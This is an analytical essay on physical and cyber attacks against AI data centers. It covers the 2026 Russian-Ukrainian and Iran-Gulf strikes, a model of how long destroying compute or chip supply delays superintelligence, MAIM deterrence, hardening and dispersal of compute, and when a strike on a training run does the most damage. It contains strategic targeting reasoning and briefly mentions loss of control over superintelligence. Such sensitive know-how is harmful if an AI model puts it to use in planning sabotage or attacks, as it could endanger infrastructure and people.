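Russia attacked Ukrainian data centers first. In late September 2026, its strikes damaged at least six, and one on September 23 cut off the internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv. Moscow said the data centers were supporting Ukraine's armed forces. These details come from *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026).

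Ukraine's reply began on the night of October 7. Over four days, its drones hit three of Yandex's six data centers. Yandex runs Russia's main search engine, as well as taxi, payment and cloud services. Ukraine then hit a site belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and one serving the social network VKontakte.

| Date in October 2026 | Owner and place | What is known of the damage |
|---|---|---|
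| 8 | Yandex, Sasovo | Fire, complete shutdown |
| 9 | Yandex, Kaluga | Part of the site damaged |
| 11 | Yandex, Vladimir | Complete shutdown |
| 14 | Sberbank, Balakovo | Damage to buildings under construction |
| 18 | VKontakte, St. Petersburg | Undisclosed |

Yandex lost three data centers but had rehearsed losing only one. The attacks interrupted payments, taxi orders, email and the company's voice assistant, and arbitration courts reportedly postponed hearings. Yandex said it could not estimate when the equipment would work again. Most experts expected repairs to take months or years, according to ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026). Russian law made recovery harder by requiring companies to store data inside the country. Ukraine had limited its own losses by keeping critical data on servers in allied European countries.

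The effect on AI is less certain. The Sasovo and Vladimir sites housed all three of the supercomputers Yandex uses to train AI models, but the company has not disclosed whether the drones damaged any of them. Mikhail Klimarev, who heads a Russian internet-freedom group, told the Associated Press that the attacks put Russia "far behind in the AI race". Martin thinks they would barely affect the global race, since Russia was already as much as three to five years behind the leaders. But he expects them to set back Russia's own efforts, because the supercomputers use Nvidia A100 chips, which sanctions make hard to replace. If those chips burned, Martin is probably right about the setback, and its length will depend mainly on how quickly Russia can buy or smuggle substitutes.

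The three Yandex sites had a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts, roughly a seventh of what Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI's site at Abilene alone. A similar campaign against an American company would have to destroy far more capacity, and the company could order new chips the next day.

### Whether a deadline drove the attacks

Neither campaign looks like an attempt to strike before the targets were hardened or dispersed. Iran struck one day after the war began, before the Emirates had started to redesign their campus. Its October threat depended on whether fighting resumed, not on how far construction had progressed. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, described his country's strikes as retaliation: "We always respond in kind." Both campaigns were part of wars that had other causes, as were many of the attacks on nuclear facilities since 1941.

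The Sberbank site comes closest to the pattern, because it was unfinished. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* describes the series of strikes as an apparent attempt to stop Russia from developing AI. But a Ukrainian news report, h.ua's *Українські дрони вночі 14 жовтня вдарили по дата-центру «Сбербанку» в Балаково* (2026), says the $1.5 billion project was due to be finished in 2030 and was already partly operating. Nothing suggests that the finished buildings would have been harder to hit. Waiting would have let Ukraine destroy more equipment, so the construction gave Ukraine no reason to strike early.

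Public comments about this strike also suggest it was retaliation. Fire Point, a Ukrainian drone maker that claimed responsibility, joked that Sberbank was taking the baton from Yandex. The strike was part of a larger attack that night. Russia said it shot down 902 drones, and Ukraine reportedly also hit energy facilities in the same city.

The first Yandex strike may have opened a much shorter window. Russia has too few air defenses to cover the whole country, and after the attacks its digital minister began discussing with the Defense Ministry how to protect Yandex's sites. Ukraine therefore had a reason to hit other data centers before Russia moved defenses to them, and it hit five in about ten days. There is no direct evidence that its commanders thought this way, and they may have just kept up a campaign that was working. If they did hurry, it was because the attacks were likely to make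 Russia add defenses, not because of anything related to AI.

These campaigns show that cheap drones can put ordinary data centers out of service for months, but they cannot show how long the loss would delay a country with dozens of large sites and a steady supply of new chips.

### How the strike model works

The 2026 model estimates how long an attacker could delay superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental work) in the United States or China by destroying part of that country's compute. It was built to test MAIM, which can deter a state only if the threatened sabotage would work.

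The calculation starts with a target, the amount of effective compute needed to train the AI that the attacker fears. Effective compute combines the number and speed of the chips with the quality of the algorithms. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* quotes a definition by Epoch AI researchers, who measure progress by the increase in scale that would give the same performance without any innovation. In symbols,

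effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

A new algorithm that needs half as much computation for the same result doubles effective compute without any new chips. The capability targets come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and include superintelligence and an AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers.

The next step is to forecast how many chips each country will have. The model starts from a forecast of the world total and uses Epoch AI's data on large sites to estimate each country's share and how each country distributes its compute among sites. China's share starts at about 14% and falls to 9% by the date of the attack, because the model assumes that the United States will partly close off China's legal imports, smuggling and remote use of foreign chips.

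An attack reduces the compute available for training and also slows progress in the second factor, algorithmic efficiency, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms and to run the AI systems that increasingly help design them. It cannot erase algorithms that the owner has already discovered.

The author then simulates an attack and calculates how much later the country would reach the target. The simulations vary the share of compute destroyed, whether the attacker also hits chip factories, whether the attacks continue, and whether the government gives the surviving chips to its leading AI company.

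### Destroying chips and stopping their production

A much simpler calculation shows why the choice of target matters. Suppose a country's stock of chips doubles every year, algorithms stay the same, and the feared model needs L times the stock the country has on the day of the attack. The attacker destroys a share x of the chips, but new ones keep arriving on schedule. Measured against the original stock, the country then has 2^t − x after t years, so the delay in years is

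log₂((L + x)/L)

The table compares this with an attack that permanently stops 90% of new production. Real factories would eventually recover, so the last two columns overstate the harm to the owner.

| Chips needed, relative to the stock on the day of the attack | Delay from destroying 90% of installed chips | Delay from stopping 90% of new chips | Delay from doing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number | 11 months | None | 3.3 years |
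| Twice as many | 6 months | 2.5 years | 3.3 years |
| Four times as many | 3.5 months | 3.0 years | 3.3 years |
| Eight times as many | 2 months | 3.1 years | 3.3 years |

If a country needs eight times its present stock of chips, it still has to acquire most of them, so losing even 90% of its current ones soon makes little difference. Stopping production instead deprives the country of the chips it would have gained over the next few years, which has no effect if it already has enough.

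The full model gives similar results. A single attack on the largest data centers, destroying between half and 90% of a country's compute, does little to delay superintelligence because new chips soon replace the lost ones. Attacks on the chip supply can cause nearly ten times as much delay. The most advanced chips come from a handful of factories, mainly those of the Taiwanese company TSMC, and the author estimates that losing these and the plants that package the chips would eliminate more than 90% of new compute for years. Attacks on the chip supply work best early, because by the time convincing evidence of dangerous AI appears, the AI's owner will probably have installed most of the chips it needs.

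Attacking factories as well as data centers adds little to the maximum delay, but the attack remains effective for longer. The largest delays come from a campaign that never stops, in which the attacker destroys 90% of existing compute and then 90% of whatever comes into service each month. If the damaged factories also produced only a tenth of their planned output, about 1% of the planned new chips would be made and survive.

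In the model, an attack in the last year before superintelligence delays it by at most three years in any scenario. The author's rule of thumb for strikes in general is a delay of one to five years. The author concludes that attacks on compute can postpone superintelligence but cannot prevent it, because a determined state will eventually build it.

### Handing the surviving chips to one company

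A government under attack would probably reallocate its remaining chips. In the model, it can transfer 90% of the surviving compute, and of all compute added later, to the leading AI company. That company stops serving customers, which previously took 37% of its best compute, and uses all its compute for AI research and training.

Suppose the leading company has a fifth of the country's compute and uses 37% of its share to serve customers, leaving 12.6% of the national total for research. An attack then destroys 90% of the country's chips, and the government gives the company nine-tenths of what is left. The company now has 9% of the original national total for research, so its research compute has fallen by less than a third.

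In the model, the government can nearly cancel the delay from a combined attack on data centers and factories by giving most of the country's surviving chips to one company. After an attack on the chip supply alone, this response can even speed up the owner, because every installed chip survives. The author's example is a Chinese blockade of Taiwan that frightens the American government into concentrating the country's chips this way. Israel's raid on Osirak may have backfired similarly.

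The calculation probably overstates how much the government could recover. An attacker would hit the largest data centers first, so the surviving chips would mostly be in smaller ones spread around the country. Ownership of those chips can change in a day, but chips in small sites with slow connections are poorly suited to a single large training run. The response would still help, because the chips could be used for experiments and for running AI research assistants.

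### Attacking before the evidence is in

The model implies that an early attack requires fewer targets and does the most damage to the supply of chips, but the evidence that would justify it does not exist yet. A rival's leader would have to risk a major war on the basis of a forecast, a kind of gamble Bernard Brodie thought politicians would avoid. If the leader waits until the danger is obvious, an attack on the factories comes too late to have much effect.

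This applies mainly to attacks on the chip supply. In the simpler calculation, destroying installed chips causes more delay the closer the owner is to its goal, because fewer replacements are due before it finishes. The delay rises from two months to eleven. A late attack is less effective in the full model because algorithms are projected to improve very quickly in the final year. Which effect is stronger depends on how fast algorithms actually improve.

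The author expects that even a late attack would need to hit several dozen sites, including chip factories, and thinks it would be extremely difficult to hit so many in a nuclear-armed country while keeping the war limited. A small attack would be easier to present as a limited act but would gain too little time.

The author considers such an attack very difficult for the United States and almost impossible for China. China would have to destroy many more targets with forces less able to operate far from home. It also depends on Nvidia chips made by TSMC, so hitting the American supply would damage its own. If the United States then retaliated in kind, China could end up further behind than before. China, which has the most reason to fear losing the race, would therefore be the least able to stop it by force.

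A nuclear-armed state with no AI industry of its own would have no compute to lose in retaliation. The author suggests that such a state might threaten both leaders in AI to prolong the period in which it can still bargain from strength. It would still face the same risk of nuclear retaliation as any other attacker, and the model does not estimate whether it could reach enough targets.

Any time gained by bombing would also be less useful than the same amount gained by agreement. An owner whose data centers had just been bombed would probably move its work to hardened sites, put it under military control and concentrate on making AI that could defeat the attacker. The author doubts that the owner would do much careful safety research under those conditions, or treat the attacker generously later.

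### How far the results depend on the assumptions

The model assumes that the owner keeps building at the planned pace. The author acknowledges that investors and insurers might not want to pay for expensive targets, but thinks a government could take over the funding. In the simpler calculation, a country that needs four times its present stock and loses 90% of its chips is delayed by 3.5 months if deliveries continue as planned. The delay is about 14 months if the attack halves all later deliveries. If an alarmed government doubles them instead, the country reaches its goal about five months early.

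The events in the Gulf support both views. Amazon has promised to replace its damaged equipment, and the Emirates are redesigning their campus instead of abandoning it. But OpenAI has held off signing its lease, and Martin notes that property insurance in the region has become more expensive. Companies that find the Gulf too dangerous can build in Louisiana. They would not have that option after an attack on the United States itself, so the Gulf is weak evidence about what investors would do then.

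Fast algorithmic progress is a more speculative assumption. The Redwood Research post guesses that effective compute could grow about a millionfold in the first year after AI takes over all the work of AI research. At that pace, algorithms would make up for losing 90% of the chips, a tenfold reduction, in two months. But the loss would also leave fewer chips for experiments, and if that cut the pace to a third, recovery would take six months. If algorithms improved only threefold a year, recovery would take about two years. The prediction that late attacks achieve little therefore depends on extremely rapid progress that nobody has yet observed, and a rival who doubted that such progress would occur could reasonably expect a longer delay.

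The third assumption is that the attacker aims only at compute. Epoch AI's analysis of how the Iran war could affect AI also focuses on compute, because Epoch AI considers it the main physical input to AI and expects the war to disrupt labor and data much less. But an attacker could slow AI down in other ways. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* lists cyberattacks and the disruption of talent separately from strikes on data centers and the chip supply. If an attack also drove away researchers or cut off power to undamaged chips, the delay could be longer than the model predicts.

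It could also be shorter. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that some AI advances do not depend on large clusters in particular places and would be hard to stop through MAIM. A developer that lost its largest campus might still make progress through better algorithms and small experiments. The strike model's estimates of algorithmic progress account for some of this, but the size of the effect is uncertain for the same reason as before.

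The author still thinks deterrence might work through cyberattacks or economic sanctions, though nobody has measured how much delay these would cause. *Against racing to AGI* warns that cyberattacks may stop being an option, because AI projects will probably become much more secure. If they become very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, a rival could stop them only with missiles, which the paper calls "a dangerously unstable situation".

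## The years of building survivable compute

Neither Iran nor Ukraine seems to have attacked data centers because their owners were about to protect them. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that a rival might, but they describe the danger only briefly. Spelled out, the argument for a dangerous construction window has five premises:

1. The owner's compute is exposed to attack now.
2. By a date that people can roughly foresee, an attack will do far less harm.
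3. A rival can see both of these things.
4. An AI program that could survive an attack would threaten the rival.
5. A strike before that date would remove the threat at a cost the rival can bear.

If all five hold, the rival has a reason to hurry. The Emirati campus is the best real case to test them on, because it is within range of a hostile neighbor's missiles and its owner is redesigning it.

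### The Emirati schedule

Construction of the campus's 1-gigawatt first phase began in 2025, and no news of a redesign appeared until September 2026.

Iran had singled out the campus well before then. In April its armed forces released a video with a map that purported to show the site, captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The location had not been public. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site was near Al Dhafra Air Base, which had come under attack during the war, as The Straits Times reports. According to The Washington Times (2026), the Revolutionary Guard reportedly threatened to hit the campus if American forces bombed Iran's electricity grid. Iran was trying to protect its power stations, so it would have had the same reason to threaten a campus that was going to stay above ground, even if its spies knew about the review by April.

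Emirati state-backed companies took measures to protect their workers at the height of the war and kept building, according to a Saudi business daily, الاقتصادية's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). By December, G42's data center company, Khazna, had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts, was beginning to commission them, and was mobilizing for the next phase, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. That capacity was due to come online in 2026, so the exposed part of the project is close to its original schedule.

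The protected part has no known schedule. If digging began in early 2027 and took the three years or more that Larry Hall gives for a bunker, the first underground hall would open in 2030 at the earliest. The planned interceptors and jammers could protect the first phase sooner.

So the campus is exposed, as the argument requires, but it is not yet a very valuable target because its two buildings have barely begun operating. If the first phase is finished before the tunnels are, the campus will have five times as much exposed computing capacity in a few years as it has now. Iran would gain by waiting, at least until the first phase is complete or well defended.

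### Other projects and their dates

Russia has moved faster, at least in issuing recommendations for protecting data centers. The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* (2026) reports that the country's digital ministry approved them within three weeks of the first strike on Yandex. The strictest apply to sites whose damage would disrupt government functions for at least an hour. Builders should put unfinished sites of this kind underground or in bunkers, and owners of existing ones should make them harder to see from the air and surround them with layers of defenses. Operators have already started to hang anti-drone netting, and the full measures could raise their prices by up to 10%.

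Rostelecom, Russia's largest internet provider, plans underground data centers that could withstand drones and some missiles. In November it was still discussing the first one with Nornickel, a mining company that knows how to build underground. According to Meduza's *Russian telecom giant Rostelecom to build underground data centers* (2026), a source at Rostelecom called this only the third level of protection, after keeping backup copies elsewhere and spreading computing over several distant sites. Backups are the quickest of the three to set up, and underground sites are the slowest. In early November, Hale (2026) reported in *Putin says Russian companies can now use foreign data centers* that President Putin was letting Russian companies use data centers abroad. This makes backups and dispersal easier, though sanctions may still limit how many advanced chips the companies can rent there.

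Mobile and quickly buried data centers exist or are in development, but they are small. The American company Armada makes the portable Galleon, which the US Navy has used aboard a warship. Armada says a Galleon can erase its own data and pass the information to another unit if it comes under threat. Armada is also working with Traysar, which has built a truck-mounted drilling platform, to develop quickly buried AI data centers for the American military (ServerNews, *Traysar и Armada разрабатывают быстрозакапываемые ИИ ЦОД для американских военных*, 2026). Such units suit an army that wants to run trained models near the front, but they are of little use for training new ones.

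Military bases have more room. In October 2025 the US Air Force invited developers to lease land on five of its bases for AI data centers. A base has guards and fences but no bunkers, and the attacks on Al Dhafra show that it can also be a target. Orbital computing is at a much earlier stage. The startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single H100 chip in November 2025, and Google plans to launch two test satellites by early 2027.

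None of these projects has a public date for a protected site close to a gigawatt, which weakens the claim that we can foresee when the exposure will end. By contrast, American officials in 1979 could tell Congress, and therefore Moscow, in which fiscal year the last MX shelter would be ready.

### How much protected compute is enough

An owner doesn't have to protect everything. The window closes once survivable compute reaches the minimum that the program needs, because an attack on the rest would then cause little delay. If s(t) is the survivable compute after t years and m(t) is the minimum at that time, the window closes at the first t for which

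s(t) ≥ m(t)

In an invented example, an owner plans to make 5 gigawatts of compute survivable at a rate of 1 gigawatt a year, and its program needs at least 3 gigawatts at the start. The window closes when survivable capacity reaches the minimum the program needs. If that minimum stays at 3 gigawatts, the window closes after three years, two years before construction ends. If better algorithms halve the minimum every year, the window closes after about 15 months, with a quarter of the plan complete (the solution to t = 3 × 0.5^t, with t in years). If the minimum doubles every year, the window never closes.

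The second column of the table gives these results. The third gives the results if the builders have to dig for two years before the first protected compute arrives.

| The program's minimum | Protected compute arrives from the start | Protected compute arrives after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 3 gigawatts | 3 years | 5 years |
| Halves every year | 15 months | 2.5 years |
| Doubles every year | Never | Never |

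Which row applies depends on the program's goal. An owner who wants a particular capability, such as a model that can find flaws in an enemy's software, needs less compute each year as algorithms improve, but one who has to keep up with the best models needs more because competitors keep adding chips. Epoch AI found that the record for a single site doubles every seven months. This suggests that the compute needed to keep up is growing even faster than in the last row, though the size of the biggest site is only a rough guide to the minimum.

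Building faster is of limited help when the minimum doubles every year. Below about 5.7 gigawatts a year, the owner never catches up. At 6 gigawatts a year, he catches up after one year, when he has the 6 gigawatts he needs. After two years he has 12 and needs 12, and from then on he falls behind again. A window can therefore reopen, and an owner who stops protecting new compute once he has enough may be exposed a year later.

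Protecting only part of the compute for a training run still reduces the delay a strike can cause. Suppose a run needs 3 gigawatts for four months, and a strike just before it starts destroys everything the owner has not protected. If 1 gigawatt survives, the run takes 12 months, a delay of eight. If 2 gigawatts survive, the delay is two months, and with 2.5 it is less than one. The first protected gigawatt makes by far the most difference, because without it the owner can't train at all until he has rebuilt. A rival who waits until the protected site is nearly finished has therefore lost most of his chance to delay the run.

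### Training across distant sites

Dispersal could provide that minimum years before any tunnel does, but only if several sites can train one model together. The obstacle is the amount of data they have to exchange. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which a terabit-per-second link can send in 16 seconds. If a training step takes 10 seconds and the sites stop to exchange a full set of adjustments after each one, the run takes 2.6 times as long. Exchanging adjustments only after every 100 steps would lengthen the run by less than 2%.

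But the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, which harms training. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method that limits this harm. In their test, eight groups of chips communicated 500 times less than usual and trained a model about as good as one trained the usual way. The models were tiny by current standards, but the method also worked in a 2025 follow-up on models of up to 10 billion weights, which are still far smaller than frontier models.

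The largest developers have mostly relied on better links between sites instead. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on chips in multiple data centers, according to its 2025 technical report. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had connected its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 1,100 kilometers apart, with dedicated fiber so they could work on the same training job. A company that can afford such links can therefore train one model across a few large sites.

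Spreading the work over many small sites with ordinary internet connections is much less advanced. The biggest such effort in early 2026 produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights. Volunteers around the world trained it on about 1.1 trillion word fragments. By the usual rule of thumb, that took about a thousandth of the computation Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, xAI's leading model of 2025.

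Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is trained to favor whatever worked, is easier to disperse. Most of the computation goes into the attempts, which distant sites can produce with slightly outdated copies of the weights. The startup Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-weight model this way in 2025 with computers on several continents. As reinforcement learning makes up more of a model's training, the model's owner has less need for giant campuses.

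Distance is not a serious problem for the Emirates, because no two sites in the country would be more than a few hundred kilometers apart, well within what Microsoft has attempted. If the government spreads its remaining 4 gigawatts over several large sites with good links, the network can survive the loss of any one of them without waiting for the mountain halls. Ukraine hit several sites over ten nights, and a rival with hundreds of drones could do the same in one. Dispersal to a handful of sites therefore protects much better against a small attack than against a campaign.

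### What a rival can and cannot see

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* calls data centers "costly to conceal and often physically vulnerable". Iran's map, if accurate, supports the point about concealment. Tunnels would also be hard to hide. Most of the Emirates is flat desert, with mountains only in parts of the north and northeast, so a satellite search for an underground data center could focus on those areas.

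A rival who watches the digging from above can estimate how fast survivable compute is growing, but not the minimum the owner needs, because that depends on the owner's algorithms and goals. In the example, the same photograph of the construction site could be consistent with the window closing in 15 months, in three years or never. Intelligence from inside the company could narrow the range, though the company's own researchers may not know how much compute their next model will need.

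This uncertainty could give a cautious rival less reason to hurry, since there may be no deadline. But a frightened rival may assume the shortest estimate, much as American analysts assumed Soviet missiles would perform at their best, and strike early.

### Whether protected compute would look like a threat

The Emirati case gives little support to the idea that a rival would fear the protected compute itself. Larry Ellison of Oracle, one of the American partners, said the first phase would be able to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced AI models. That would be very useful to the Emirates, but it seems unlikely to frighten Iran into a war. Iran's stated grievance against the data centers it hit was their support for the American military, which a bunker would not change.

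The fear is easier to imagine between the United States and China. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI*, the article that presented the strike model, sets out what a Chinese government would have to believe before it bombed American data centers. It would need good evidence that the United States was on the verge of superintelligence. It would also have to believe that the United States could then overcome China's nuclear deterrent and would use that power aggressively, and that an attack was worth the risk of American retaliation. According to the article, both governments have so far largely overlooked America's advantage in a race to superintelligence and are competing mainly to put AI to use in their economies.

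The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) gives an AI-generated summary of a report by CNAS, a Washington think tank. The summary describes the report as suggesting strikes on the data centers to keep China from reaching AGI first, and adds that critics have widely called the idea reckless. The report is not American policy, but it gives Chinese planners an argument for building data centers underground, regardless of what they intend to do with AI.

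Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, make a different argument, that hardening is itself alarming, partly because of what it reveals about the owner's intentions. If an owner protects its AI project and dismisses requests for transparency and negotiation, they write, other states will have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions".

How much a bunker reveals about its owner's intentions depends on whether peaceful owners build them too. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that the owner wants to dominate it, and that 90% of owners with that aim would harden their sites. If only 10% of peaceful owners would do the same, news of a bunker raises the rival's estimate from 20% to 69%. If 60% would, the estimate rises only to 27%. The 10% figure was reasonable before 2026, because a company with no enemies had little reason to pay for a bunker.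 Since then, drones have damaged data centers in at least four countries, and ordinary internet providers are planning to build underground. Hendrycks and Khoja wrote before these attacks, and their inference is weaker now, at least for owners who remain willing to negotiate.

### What a strike would prevent

A strike during construction would destroy the exposed chips, but the threat in the argument is the protected site, which the owner could fill with new chips when it opens. A strike on the excavation would mostly destroy concrete and digging equipment, which are far easier to replace than chips. To stop the owner from building survivable compute, a rival would have to keep attacking or cut off the supply of chips. Judging by the strike model, even this would delay the owner by only a few years.

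An attack can also speed up the construction it is meant to prevent. In Russia and the Emirates, as at Natanz after the 2020 explosion, the attack came first and started the period of construction. The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026) reports that the sites hit account for about 11% of Russia's data center capacity and that full repairs could take up to six months. Russian companies will probably repair their exposed sites long before they have any underground, so Ukraine will be able to hit the exposed sites again.

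A rival may also prefer to let the owner harden its compute. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that protecting an AI project takes so much time and effort that it would badly hurt the owner's ability to compete. They treat this as a reason why projects will remain vulnerable, but it also gives a rival a reason not to interrupt the work. If a bunker costs twice as much as an ordinary building and takes twice as long to build, a competitor that builds above ground in the meantime will gain on the owner without attacking. This applies only to a rival with its own AI program. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a country with a weak one, such as Russia, might turn to preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting the leaders or stealing their models.

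Iran has already accepted the consequences of firing on the Emirates. Nuclear weapons make a strike between the United States and China too dangerous, unless their leaders come to fear a rival's AI more than a nuclear war.

### Half-built sites, gradual progress and ordinary growth

One objection is that a half-built data center is a poor target, because the chips are the most valuable part and arrive last. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) cites specialists who expected that, after the fires at Yandex, cleaning soot from the machines could take months but replacing damaged Nvidia chips could take years. A building without chips has nothing that takes years to replace, except perhaps its electrical transformers.

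This objection is a good answer to anyone who expects a rival to bomb the bunker. But an owner still running its models in the old buildings remains exposed, because those buildings will stay full of chips until the bunker opens. The objection is strongest for a newcomer like the Emirates, which has few AI chips in any building yet, and weakest for the United States, where an old site can be among the largest in the world.

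Gradual construction is a more serious difficulty for the argument. A rival is most tempted to strike when it sees a last chance, and survivable compute that arrives hall by hall never presents one. In the four-month training run example, the delay from a strike shrinks from eight months to two as the second gigawatt arrives, but the rival doesn't lose much on any one day. Leaders may invent a deadline anyway, as Ehud Barak did when he said Iran would reach immunity in about nine months. Protection also does sometimes come suddenly. An air defense battery can arrive in a week, and a single tunnel might protect a gigawatt on the day it opens.

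Ordinary commercial growth may close the window of vulnerability without any bunkers. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) write in *The Compute Coalition* that the biggest American technology companies will spend some $670 billion on compute clusters in 2026, and that worldwide spending on data centers will reach almost $1 trillion. Each additional site reduces the share of total compute that any one attack can destroy. In Saudi Arabia, the state-backed firm Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts of capacity and says it is on schedule despite the war. When compute spreads this way, a rival has no announcement to react to. But the same spending raises the amount of compute a developer needs to stay at the frontier, and *Can the U.S. and China deny AI* predicts that most new chips will keep going into a few very large sites. The United States may therefore be able to withstand the loss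 of any one campus while its leading company still depends on two or three.

The transition can also make an owner temporarily more vulnerable. An owner with two equal sites loses half its compute if a rival destroys one. But if it has shut down one site to move the chips into a bunker, an attack on the other leaves it with no working compute until the move is complete. Owners can avoid this by putting new chips in the bunker and leaving the old ones in place. They would often prefer to do this anyway, because chips become outdated within a few years.

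Relying on one site in the meantime is harder to avoid. According to *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026), Khazna is about to deliver a 100-megawatt AI data center in the emirate of Ajman, in addition to the first 200 megawatts at the Abu Dhabi campus. The campus will then have two-thirds of the two sites' combined capacity. Its share will rise to about 90% when its first phase reaches a gigawatt, and will fall to about a fifth only when the other 4 gigawatts are running elsewhere. If the Emirates keep to this order of construction, their AI compute will be most concentrated at the campus, which Iran has already put on a map, in the years just before the dispersed sites open.

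## The weeks before a decisive training run finishes

A training run looks like a clearer case of a closing window than a bunker does, because it is over in weeks or months, while a bunker takes years to dig and may protect part of its owner's compute long before it is complete. During the run, a rival can still prevent the model from being created, but once the run ends, the owner has a file that it can copy to any continent. If a closing window tempts rivals to attack, as Hendrycks and colleagues warn, the temptation should be greatest shortly before such a run ends.

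### The threat to sabotage a bid for dominance

Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed MAIM, predict that a state will sabotage a rival's AI project if the rival is closing in on superintelligence. The state cannot know whether the rival will use superintelligence for conquest or lose control of it, and either could end the state's independence. If every major power expects such sabotage from the others, none will make an open bid for dominance. The sabotage would begin with spying and hidden interference, and could escalate through open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centers. The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, or MAD, the Cold War standoff in which any nuclear attack would have brought a devastating reply.

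They worry most about what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation designs the next. This could turn a short lead into a huge one. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, an April 2025 reply to the proposal, Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States. If automated research made progress ten times faster, the leader would make as much progress in those six months as it would have made in five years at the old pace.

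The argument places the danger specifically in the last weeks of a training run only if four more assumptions hold. One particular run must decide the contest, and the rival must be able to learn when that run will end. A strike before that date must deny the owner something that a later strike would not. The rival must also believe all this and accept the consequences of attacking.

### When a strike causes the most delay

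Suppose a run should take 90 days, and a strike destroys the site that hosts it. The owner has a quarter as much computing power elsewhere, so whatever work remains takes four times as long. If the strike comes on day t and the checkpoints survive in another place, the remaining 90 − t days of work take 4 × (90 − t) days. The delay is

3 × (90 − t)

If the checkpoints burn with the site, the owner has to start again, and the whole run takes 360 days from the day of the strike. The delay is then

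270 + t

| Day of the strike | Delay if the checkpoints survive | Delay if they burn with the site |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 255 days | 275 days |
| 45 | 135 days | 315 days |
| 85 | 15 days | 355 days |

On day 5 the owner has little work to lose, so the checkpoints hardly matter. By day 85, recovery takes about two weeks with them and almost a year without them. The last weeks are the best time to strike if the strike also destroys the checkpoints, and the worst time if it doesn't.

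A careful owner can easily keep its checkpoints safe by copying them to another region. A checkpoint might be eight times as large as the weights alone, because it includes records that the training software needs to resume, but a terabit-per-second link could still send one for a trillion-weight model in about two minutes. Even an owner who did this only once a week would lose at most seven days of work, which would take 28 days to redo at a quarter of the speed. The strike on day 85 would then delay the run by at most 43 days instead of 355.

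An owner who fears theft may not want copies of the unfinished model stored elsewhere. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which argues against racing to superintelligence, points out that extreme security would probably concentrate a project and leave it more exposed to a single attack. A secret government project in one guarded compound is therefore the most likely to lose months of work in one attack, and a rival is also least likely to know its schedule.

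Hidden sabotage, by contrast, does more damage the longer it goes unnoticed, so a saboteur has a reason to begin early. If somebody tampered with the model on day 5 and the owner noticed on day 85, the owner could not trust any checkpoint saved in between. It would lose 80 days of work even if every chip still worked. Copies in other regions would not help, because they would contain the same fault.

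The end of the run also matters less than it seems. If the only copy of the model is at the site, a strike would destroy it just as surely on day 91, after the run has finished, as on day 89, and the window stays open until a copy leaves the site. If there are copies elsewhere, the delay a strike would cause has been shrinking since the first day, and a strike on day 89 sets the owner back three days.

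By then the owner also has a model nearly as good as the finished one. On day 85 it has had 94% of its training. Under the scaling law that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, stopping there would raise the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only about 0.3%. The actual increase would probably be larger, because developers usually finish with a phase of smaller adjustments that improves the model more than its length suggests. But the owner could carry out that phase on its surviving chips.

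A strike after the run would still limit how much the owner could use the model, because a finished model needs chips to run on. If the danger comes from thousands of copies of the model designing weapons, an owner who loses three-quarters of its chips can run only a quarter as many copies. Katzke and Futerman argue that an attack has to come before the superintelligence exists, because if rivals could still restrain its owner afterwards, it would not have given the owner a decisive military advantage. That reasoning is true by definition, but their conclusion assumes that the owner gains the advantage as soon as the model exists. Someone still has to build and test the weapons that the model designs, and a rival could attack during that time.

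A rival with good spies may even want the run to finish. On day 85 it could steal an almost complete model without starting a war, and a week later it could steal the complete one. Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for the leading state, whose rivals will keep up if espionage works and may attack if it fails. Stolen weights are of limited use to a country with too few chips to run many copies, but they are still worth more than a 15-day delay.

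### Whether one run decides the contest

Developers now build a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and can matter just as much, so a rival who treats the end of pretraining as the deadline for acting may have the wrong date. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called V3 in December 2024. Less than a month later it released R1, made largely by applying reinforcement learning to the same base model, and R1 was far better at mathematics. In 2025 xAI indicated that it had used about as much computation for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for pretraining.

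New versions follow each other quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 that November and GPT-5.2 in December, and had reached GPT-6 Astra by the autumn of 2026. None of these releases looked like the last chance to stop the company. The leading developers also have stronger unreleased models, so a rival who studies the version on sale sees an earlier stage of the work.

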